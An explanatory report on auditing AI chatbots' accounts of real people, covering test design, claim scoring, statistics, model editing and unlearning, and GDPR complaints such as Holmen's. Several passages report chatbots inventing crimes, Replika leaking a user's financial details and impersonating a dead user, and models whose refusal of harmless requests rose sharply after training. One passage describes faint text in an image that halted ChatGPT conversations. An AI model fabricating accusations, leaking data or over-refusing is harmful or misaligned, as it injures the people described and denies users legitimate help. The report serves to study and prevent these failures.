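A system that writes a fair biography of R. may still accuse him of murder in a background check, so the auditor should test each name with several kinds of request. *SafePyramid* has everyday examples, including a school newsletter item about a bus driver "under criminal investigation", a job reference that mentions a manager's dismissal for theft, and a church bulletin about a volunteer's removal.

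As in training, the requests should include leading questions, some with false premises about crimes or honours and a few with surprising but true premises. The auditor should also ask for very short accounts, continue some conversations for several turns, and repeat requests.

Magnussen and Böhme want a test to count only the errors that the model introduces, not those it copies from an inaccurate source. That helps a developer find the cause, but a false accusation copied from a source harms the person just as much as one the model invents. The audit should report the total number of errors and how many were already in the documents the system retrieved.

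### The Apertus test

One of the few tests of this kind that a developer has published appears in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026), the October 2026 technical report on the Swiss open model Apertus 1.5. It covers the case where an ordinary user looks up a real person and receives damaging information that is partly false. The testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would accept a made-up lawsuit as real. They also looked for biographies that had enough correct detail to identify a private person but made false statements about that person's life. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has little training text and uses a different alphabet.

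The model refused the vast majority of requests. When it did answer, it added disclaimers or wrote something that readers could not reasonably connect with a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. The model also did worse in Serbian on the developers' test of harmful health advice, so the weakness probably isn't specific to accusations. The developers judged the model better than other common open models and released it.

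Xu and colleagues were right to choose a language likely to cause trouble, because an English-only test would have missed the main fault. But they don't report the number of names, prompts or failures, so nobody can calculate an error rate or tell whether the next version is better. The refusals are also hard to interpret. On a separate test of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the larger model's refusal rate rose from 3% to 68% during post-training, and the smaller model's from 4% to 82%. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, but such a large rise suggests that the models became more likely to refuse in general. A refusal to describe a private person doesn't show that the model can describe that person accurately. An audit should therefore report correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, as the PersonQA figures allow.

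### Scoring claim by claim

An auditor can check the system's answers with *claim-level scoring*, which splits each answer into single factual claims and checks each one. The best-known version, *FActScore* (2023), used biographies because they contain specific facts and cover people of many nationalities, professions and levels of fame.

"FActScore" (2023) tested three systems by asking each for "a bio" of people with Wikipedia articles. A language model split each biography into short facts, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which searched the Web. Today's systems do far better. The human work cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduced an automated version of the check.

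Later projects used models for most of the work. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) used one small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, both to split biographies into claims and to check those claims against Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, points out that the score measures precision, meaning how much of what the system wrote is supported. It does not measure what the system left out, so a banker's biography that omits his fraud can still score 100%.

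An average score also doesn't show how harmful the errors are. If a system writes 1,000 biographies of 20 claims each and 99.5% of the claims are supported, 100 are not. The score would be the same whether those were 100 wrong graduation years or 100 false accusations of murder. The auditor should therefore also report the share of accounts that contain at least one seriously damaging false claim.

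A checker that searches for R.'s name will also find articles about the murderer who shares it, and may mark "served time for murder" as supported. To prevent this, the auditor has to prepare a file on the intended person and check claims only against that file.

### Grading more than truth

A true claim can still be unfair, so each claim needs separate grades for support, severity, relevance and placement. Here are the grades for four claims from the poor biography of R., which merged him with the murderer:

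| Claim | Supported? | Severity | Relevant? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He served time for murder | No | Ruinous | It is about another man | First sentence |
| He was a convicted burglar | Yes | Serious | No | First sentence, before his job |
| He was born in 1968 | Uncertain | Minor | Yes | Acceptable |
| His daughter runs a named street's bakery | Yes | Serious for her | No | Should not appear |

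Ordinary claim-level scoring would penalise an uncertain birth year and reward naming the workplace of the subject's daughter. To measure how prominent a damaging claim is, the auditor can record whether it appears in the first sentence and what share of the words it takes up.

Magnussen and Böhme sort errors about people into eight categories: fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. Their example of an identity error merges two senators named Grundy into one man who served in both the 1830s and 1929–30. For context, they imagine a model reporting Bob Marley's lyric about shooting a sheriff as something he said in an interview. These categories help a developer find the causes of errors but don't measure harm, because a wrong hobby and an invented murder can both be errors of fact.

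A judge model can assess severity more consistently if it works through short questions. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting criminal defamation under German law. The system checks whether a statement has an identifiable target, whether it disparages that target, and whether it is mainly a claim of fact or a value judgement. An auditor would have to change the first question because it excludes dead people, so the judge would stop before considering a false murder accusation against someone dead, such as R.

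### Human raters and the EBU and BBC study

People have to do some of the grading, partly to check the judge model. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest such exercises for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one.

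Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader, which is a useful standard for accounts of people too. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

Several errors concerned named people. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT also made an error about a man whose murder conviction was quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. It wrote that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but they had done so while his appeal was under way. The BBC's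 reviewer considered this unfair to the police. A checker that looked only for false statements about the man himself would have missed this error.

The study covers news, so 45% is not an error rate for biographies. The broadcasters were also judging how assistants used the broadcasters' own journalism, which each question asked the assistant to use where possible. A second check of the ratings concentrated on the significant problems reviewers had reported, which removes false alarms but finds few of the problems reviewers missed.

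The figures also go out of date quickly. Among answers that the BBC alone reviewed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A developer should likewise repeat its audit after every major change to the model or search system.

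Before relying on human ratings, the auditor should have at least two people grade the same accounts independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when problems are rare. Suppose two raters each mark 50 of 1,000 accounts as unfair but have only 20 of those in common. They agree on 94% of the accounts, mostly because both pass the ordinary ones. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

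κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each marked 5% of accounts at random would agree on 90.5% of all accounts, so κ = (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, is more suitable when there are several raters or missing ratings.

Low agreement about whether a source supports a claim usually means that the instructions are unclear or the raters are careless. But reasonable people may disagree about relevance. A journalist and someone with an old conviction, for example, may read R.'s biography differently, and the auditor should report that disagreement, not just the majority vote.

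### How much a clean result proves

Finding no false accusations does not mean the system never makes them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit finds no false accusations in 30,000 answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A system that writes a million accounts a day could still make 100 false accusations daily. One failure in the audit raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of answers checked, so the auditor would need about 47,000 answers to support the same claim.

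The answers also have to be independent. If the audit asks 30 questions about each of 1,000 people, a model that links one man to a murder may repeat the accusation in many of its answers about him. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how strongly those answers tend to be right or wrong together. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the 30,000 answers are equivalent to about 4,400 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,500. Adding people therefore lowers the bound more than adding questions about the same people.

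### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model makes reading 30,000 answers affordable, but it misses some bad answers and flags some good ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it passes. Both kinds of mistake affect the flagged rate:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

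Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 2% of answers, the estimated share of bad answers is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 answers, about 112 would be bad. The judge would flag 101 of them and 99 good answers, so almost half its flags would be false alarms.

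The estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If it were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the same 2% flag rate would imply a true rate of zero. If people checked 1,000 good answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 10, the specificity would be uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way. With that uncertainty alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.8%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of how private texts were, using 25 texts from each of ten datasets. The average rating was 2.4 from people and 2.6 from models, with higher numbers meaning more private. People and models can still disagree about individual texts when their averages are this close, and even a slight tendency to flag too much matters when real failures are rare.

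For serious accusations, people should read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. They should also insert known errors about invented people to measure how many the judge misses. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 finds nothing in 30,000 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/(0.9 × 30,000), slightly above 1 in 10,000. The auditor should measure sensitivity separately in each language, because a judge that misses errors in Serbian would make the Serbian accounts look safer than they are.

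### Changing one fact

A fact-checker can't decide whether R.'s burglary belongs in his biography, but an auditor can use one-fact pairs to check whether the model follows the relevance test. The auditor gives the model two versions of an invented person's file that differ in one fact, asks for a short biography from each, and records whether each biography mentions the conviction.

The model passes a pair only if it gets both answers right. The audit needs new cases, because the model may have memorised the ones from training.

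In some pairs, the auditor should change only a fact that ought to make no difference, such as the person's name. Since a model's answers can vary even when the request is the same, the auditor should also run identical requests twice. If the model adds or drops the conviction in 8% of identical repeats and in 9% of pairs that differ only in the name, the name has had little apparent effect. With a few hundred pairs, rates of 8% and 25% would be strong evidence of unequal treatment.

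### Comparing groups

Swapping names in an otherwise identical file is the cleanest way to compare groups. But names differ in more than the group they suggest, such as how common they are. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examines how models process first names unequally, and uses name counts from Florida's 2022 voter register to match names before comparing them. Without matching, an auditor might mistake the effect of a rare name for an effect of ethnicity. The study also notes that a first name does not determine anyone's race or gender, so the results describe names and not the people who have them.

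Small samples can mislead. If a system makes serious errors about 2% of people in one country and 1% in another, with 1,000 tested in each, the margin of error on that one-point difference is slightly more than one point, so the auditor could not rule out chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, the audit would need about 2,300 people in each group. Testing ten languages also allows 45 comparisons between pairs, and about two of them would look significant by chance even if the system treated every language equally. The auditor should choose the main comparisons in advance and retest any surprising result with new names.

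### What models associate with ordinary names

It is much harder to find the truth about a private individual than about a senator. Researchers have tried to measure what models associate with names, first for well-documented people and then for ordinary ones.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 sentence templates. They cover 243 kinds of personal fact, from occupation to criminal convictions. The method measures how surprising a model finds a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", and compares the true value with false alternatives. If S is the model's surprise at a value, that value's score is

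[S(generic person) − S(named person)] − α × the average of [S(generic person) − S(similar name)]

The first bracket measures how much the name makes the value less surprising. The second part subtracts the effect that similar names would have, weighted by α. In tests on 200 people and 15 open models, larger models had memorised more facts, and models had memorised more about people with a greater presence on the Web.

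An auditor could adapt this method to look for false links, such as one between Brian Hood and a bribery conviction, before users encountered them. The result would show an association inside the model, but not whether the model would state it in a biography.

Commercial chatbots do not let outsiders measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence of their choosing. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) instead asked eight models to complete fragments such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", with random letters as alternatives. The answers converged on one value more strongly for 100 famous people than for 100 invented names. But an auditor should not assume a consistent answer is correct, because many models kept wrongly answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand somebody used.

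303 volunteers from the European Union tested GPT-4o on their own names, choosing from 50 kinds of fact. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of these kinds, including gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%) and eye colour (74%). Staufer and Morehouse argue that this is not all guesswork, because the model also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But blue eyes are uncommon only relative to the world's population, and most of the volunteers were White Europeans, among whom they are common. A model that guessed "heterosexual" for everyone would also usually be right.

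A later paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), accepts that an answer alone does not show whether a model remembered a fact or guessed it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 50% for volunteers who thought their names revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for the others, which suggests that many answers came from cues in the name. GPT-4o is an old model now, but remembered facts and guesses are still hard to tell apart in newer ones. A correct guess about someone's sexual orientation can harm them as much as a remembered fact.

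### Whose names to use

An audit can harm the people it is meant to protect. An auditor who tests a system by asking why a named private person killed somebody has to write a false accusation, and the system may add details to it. The text then stays in logs, goes to raters and perhaps to another company's judge model, and may appear in a published example. Looking up a private person's record to check an answer also creates a new file on them.

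For public figures and the long dead, auditors can usually check answers against published sources. For everyone else there are three main options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main gap | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | The auditor knows every fact | Cannot reveal what a model has learned about a real person | A real person may have the same name |
| Consenting volunteers | They can check answers about themselves | They may avoid sensitive questions | The model's provider receives their names |
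| Privacy-protected logs | They contain real requests | The truth is often unknown | The people described have not consented |

Auditors should use invented people for leading questions about crimes and for one-fact pairs. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) checked its control names against Wikidata, a public database, to exclude notable people. Most private individuals have no entry there, so the check cannot rule them out. Auditors should therefore include an invented town and employer in the request and avoid publishing accusations attached to a plausible full name.

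Tests with volunteers can reveal errors about ordinary people that tests with invented names would miss. But in the study of EU residents, fewer than 3% chose to test their phone number or a medical condition, although both were among the facts that people in an earlier survey worried about most. People with criminal records may be even less willing to take part. The researchers' tool kept volunteers' full answers in their browsers, but the provider still received their names and the first two characters of each answer. A developer testing its own model can avoid sending names to another company.

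Logs show which names people ask about and how they phrase their questions, so auditors can use them to weight the overall estimate. To limit the intrusion, a program can analyse the conversations in the developer's existing storage and release only totals. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to those totals so that they depend very little on any one conversation. At a common setting, the noise typically changes a count by one or two, which hardly matters for a count of 400 failures but makes a count of three nearly useless. The method is therefore better for measuring common faults than for finding a rare false accusation.

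## Correcting an account after a complaint

Even a careful audit will miss some false accusations, and the person described or a relative may find them. Suppose that a month after R.'s death, his daughter asks a chatbot about him and reads that he served a sentence for murder. She takes a screenshot and writes to the company.

### From complaint to cause

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes an online complaint form. The form asks for the personal details that appeared, links to the chats, precise reasons for removing the information, and proof of identity. Anthropic asks for the prompt, screenshots or details of the answer, or the pages it cited. Users can choose "Report legal issue" under a Gemini response, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. These procedures suit people who have seen the answer themselves. Ashley MacIsaac heard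 about the answer concerning him from concert organisers, so a company should be willing to run the question itself when the complainant has no link to send.

If the company doesn't ask for proof of identity, a builder could pose as a competitor and have everything about that competitor removed. An identity document also gives a date of birth, which helps to separate people with the same name. But it is a lot to ask somebody who only wants to report a false murder accusation to send a passport to the company whose product generated it. Whether an accusation is false doesn't depend on who reports it, so the company could ask for identification only when somebody wants true information removed.

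The company next tries to reproduce the answer, using the same words, language and settings. One answer without the accusation proves little, since answers vary. If the accusation appears in 5% of answers, 20 attempts will miss it about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

To find the cause, the company can change one part of the system at a time. If the murder still appears with web search switched off, the model probably learned the link in training. If it appears only with search on, somebody should read the retrieved pages. One of them may contain the error, or they may be accurate reports about the other man that the model wrongly applied to R. If the murder appears only when the question mentions it, the model is accepting the question's false premise.

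The cause can also determine who has to respond. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, separates the model from the rest of the system, because personal data in an answer may come from a database that another company added. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* explains that the request should then go to that company. Someone whom a tenant-screening service has confused with a burglar probably won't know which company that is, so the developer should at least tell them.

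OpenAI judges accuracy from what the complainant sends and says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". That is reasonable when two business partners disagree about who cheated whom, but unfair when the model has invented a crime, because an innocent person can seldom disprove the accusation. The company should look for the source that the written rule requires and withdraw the claim if there is none.

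### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it can break | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | An error copied from a web page | Very little | Well for retrieval, but a trained model keeps the old version |
| Block the name | Any answer containing the name | Answers about everyone who shares it | Fails with a new spelling or in a product without the block |
| Add an instruction or a checked note | Mix-ups and outdated outcomes | Can leak a secret it contains | Until the model ignores it or an update drops it |
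| Edit the model | One learned link | Related facts and facts about namesakes | May fail when the question changes |
| Unlearning | A set of learned facts | Knowledge close to those facts | Often partly reversible |
| Retrain | Errors and private facts in the training text | Other behaviour may change | Well for removed text, but new inventions remain possible |

When a page is wrong, correcting it is the best place to start, since this helps human readers and every other system that retrieves the page. But it doesn't help Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT falsely said had killed his children, because no page is known to have made that claim.

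### The name ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it had to write the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a fixed filter that blocked the model's output before it reached the user. Five other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. OpenAI had agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about Hood, and the block on his name may date from then. ChatGPT had invented a scandal about Turley and a newspaper article reporting it.

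Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, was also on the list. He had written about using European law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, and OpenAI apparently responded by blocking his name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests this link but says much of the explanation for the list is speculation. OpenAI said only that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

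Many people are called David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer, showed that putting the name in faint lettering on a picture of an equation would end a conversation for no visible reason. The owner of a website could have used the same trick to stop ChatGPT from reading a page. The filters did not apply to OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models, so those companies' products could still have repeated the original falsehoods.

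The block also led Reddit users to guess which David Mayer had something to hide. They settled on one man, but Ars Technica found no evidence that he was involved. Blocking R.'s name would invite similar guesses about him and stop people from asking about the boxing club or the murder trial.

Entrepreneur reported that after OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant. That reply protects every David Mayer better than the block did. In an emergency, a company could block the combination of R.'s name and the murder for a few days while it investigates, without blocking the name itself. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that the CNIL likewise prefers general rules against generating personal data over lists of names.

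### Notes, edits and unlearning

For a mix-up like R.'s, the most useful quick repair is for the system to attach a short, checked note to any question containing the name. The note could explain that two men have had this name and that the bus driver was not the one convicted of murder. It should contain only what any user may read, because an instruction such as "do not mention R.'s burglary" would reveal the burglary to anyone who got the model to repeat it.

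*Model editing* changes the model itself by finding and altering the internal numbers, or *weights*, that link a name to a fact. Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether other facts then change as they should. If an edit gives a celebrity a new son, for example, the model's answers should also include him as a brother of the celebrity's daughter. The editing methods often failed, and stating the new fact in the request worked better. Even after an edit removes R.'s murder conviction, the model's answers might therefore still include how long he spent in prison. Because the model has attached both men's histories to one name, the edit could also make it generate false claims that the real murderer is innocent.

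*Unlearning* trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Usually, the model is trained to make the unwanted text less likely and also trained on other text so that it keeps the rest of its knowledge. In 2024 Maini and colleagues built a test called TOFU, in which small models learned details about 200 invented authors and then had to forget some of them. None of the methods they tried produced a model that behaved as if it had never learned about those authors.

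Facts removed from a model by unlearning can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer compresses an unlearned model by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the material they were meant to lose before rounding, and 83% after rounding to four bits per weight. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding undid most of the change. Those tests used news articles and books, not biographies, and newer methods may resist this better. A developer should still test the compressed version that users will receive.

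Even perfect unlearning would be the wrong remedy for many false accusations. It suits true private facts, such as an old phone number. But if the model invented Holmen's crime, there was no record of it to remove. Unlearning could make matters worse for R., the bus driver, because it would leave the model with information about only one man of that name, the murderer. Keeping R.'s documents out of the next training run could have the same effect.

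Retraining lets the developer remove bad pages and add good ones. The CNIL accepts that a developer may retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once, and says that contracts can require customers to use the updated version. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it expects strong filters on the output. Someone accused of murder in a model's output cannot wait months for the next version, so the company needs a quicker repair in the meantime.

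### Checking that the correction lasts

Suppose the accusation appeared in 12 of 200 test answers before the repair and in none of 200 afterwards. The company can be 95% confident that the remaining rate is below about 1.5%, at least for questions like those it tested. It should also test other wordings, languages, follow-up questions and every product that uses the model. Some tests should ask about the other man with the same name and about R.'s real life, because refusing to discuss either of them would also be a fault.

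The company should then turn each complaint into a test and repeat that test whenever it changes the model or the search system, to check whether the false claim still appears. Jimmy Keene alleges that Google repeated a false claim nearly a year after he reported it. Because the tests contain accusations against real people, few employees should have access to them.

Correcting a false account does not inform the people who have already read it. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but a chatbot company would have to search its users' conversations to find out whom to tell, which would intrude on their privacy.

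### Accuracy and erasure in the Holmen complaint

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct errors without delay, even if nobody complains. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) lists the separate rights individuals can use, including rectification under Article 16 and erasure under Article 17.

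The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) relied on Article 5 when it complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf on 20 March 2025. ChatGPT's answer was false about the crimes but right about his home town and the number of his sons, which made it easier to believe. He had written to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and train the model further so that it would be accurate about him. It also requested a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

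OpenAI replied that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. By then ChatGPT could search the Web and no longer repeated the false story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb, which filed the complaint, credits the search feature. If so, the false association may still be in the model and could reappear when a search fails. The original conversation also still existed at the time of the complaint.

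The legal question is what accuracy means for a program that predicts words. OpenAI warns that its models' output may be wrong, and noyb treats the warning as an admission that the company cannot comply with the law. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, still tells users not to rely on the accuracy of answers. In it, the company promises to consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

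Hamburg's regulator has some sympathy with developers. According to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, it thinks a model holds no separate record of each person, so applying the accuracy rule in the traditional sense may be neither feasible nor appropriate. The CNIL, by contrast, cites a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that the GDPR often applies to models because they can memorise personal data.

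Nobody can open a model and correct the line about Holmen, for the reason given in the Hamburg argument. But the user reads a sentence about him, and a company can check that sentence, filter it or supply a source that contradicts it. These steps are reasonable even if perfect accuracy is impossible.

No regulator has yet decided the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads it, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly does sales work and that the company makes the important decisions in the United States. Twenty months after the filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, and its last recorded step is an update from the Irish regulator on 30 June 2025.

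An earlier complaint has followed the same route. In April 2024 noyb complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). The Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then decided it was not solely responsible for the case. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

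### Complaints on behalf of the dead

R.'s daughter cannot use the GDPR on her father's behalf, because it does not cover the dead unless a country has added its own rules. OpenAI accepts requests from a "legally authorised representative" but does not say whether a dead person's executor or child counts. The murderer may have a clearer right to complain than she does, because he is alive and the false account attributes his crime to a man who died in 2026.

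Companies have done more to prepare for the deaths of their users than for dead people their systems write about. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reviewed the policies of popular chatbots and large technology companies, and found that most respond to a user's death by closing the account or handing it over. Apple, for example, lets a contact chosen by the user see some stored data if they have an access key and a death certificate, while Microsoft requires a court order or subpoena.

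They also ran a small test with six accounts, split between ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented a name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number for each account. A day later they asked what would happen after the user's death, and then posed as a friend of a user who had died. When asked to delete or transfer the account, ChatGPT referred them to OpenAI. It refused to reveal personal details or imitate the dead user, but it indicated that the friend could delete the chat history without proof of death. Replika revealed personal and financial details and agreed to play the dead person.

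The test is too small to show how often either chatbot behaves this way, and a chatbot's description of its maker's procedures is weak evidence of what the company does. But the test shows why a company should not leave such requests to the model. Van Kempen and colleagues propose that companies let users choose in advance whether their data is deleted after death or control of it passes to their heirs, and that companies limit any later use to purposes the users agreed to. These principles are sensible for a person's own chats but fit badly with accounts written by others, because R. never owned the court report of his burglary and his heirs cannot inherit control of it.

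A better rule would depend on what the complaint is about. Any friend, historian or stranger who finds a newspaper report contradicting a statement about a dead person should be able to report the error, as should anyone else who knows the statement is false. The night porter in the philosophers' example should not lose protection because he left no family. Requests to remove true information should come from a close relative or an executor, and should carry most weight while the death is recent.

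Even then, relatives should get only what the written rule already provides. R.'s daughter can ask the company to leave the burglary out of short biographies, but not to hide it from someone studying burglary trials in the town. The granddaughter of Oscar Toepffer, the Nazi-era official in Hamburg, could ask a company to correct errors about him or leave out an irrelevant illness, but not to omit what he did in office.

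Relatives who want to suppress a true account of a dead person have an advantage, because the company hears only their side through a private complaint form. The people the dead person harmed do not know about the request. The company should keep a record of what it removed and why, and reconsider if a victim or a historian later objects.

### Who should decide

The company has to make the first decision, because only it can run the system, inspect its logs and change an answer within hours. But it is also judging its own product, and it may find it cheapest to send a standard reply to a bus driver's daughter and give in to a politician with a lawyer. A deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal would make both harder.

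Complaining to a regulator is free, and the regulator can order changes or impose fines, but the Holmen complaint shows how slowly it can act. The Irish regulator's workload is also growing, with contacts up 45% in 2025 and 60% above 2024 levels in early 2026, partly because people now use language models to draft complaints (Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026)). Regulators are better suited to investigating a company that repeatedly ignores complaints than to deciding whether an old conviction belongs in someone's biography.

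Courts can be faster. The Munich court ruled against Google less than four months after the publisher's lawyer first wrote to the company. Judges can also hear witnesses, which helped Mr Justice Warby tell a remorseful offender from an evasive one. But few families can afford a lawsuit over a paragraph, and in England R.'s family would have no claim.

A press-style ombudsman could handle complaints that regulators and courts don't cover. IPSO already decides whether a newspaper had good reason to mention a relative's conviction, and a similar body could apply a published rule to AI-generated accounts, including accounts of the dead. It could hear from historians and victims as well as the family, and publish its decisions without naming private individuals. However, companies would have to agree to fund it and follow its decisions. Disputes over whether a serious crime took place should still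 go to court if a court will hear them, because an ombudsman cannot compel witnesses to testify.
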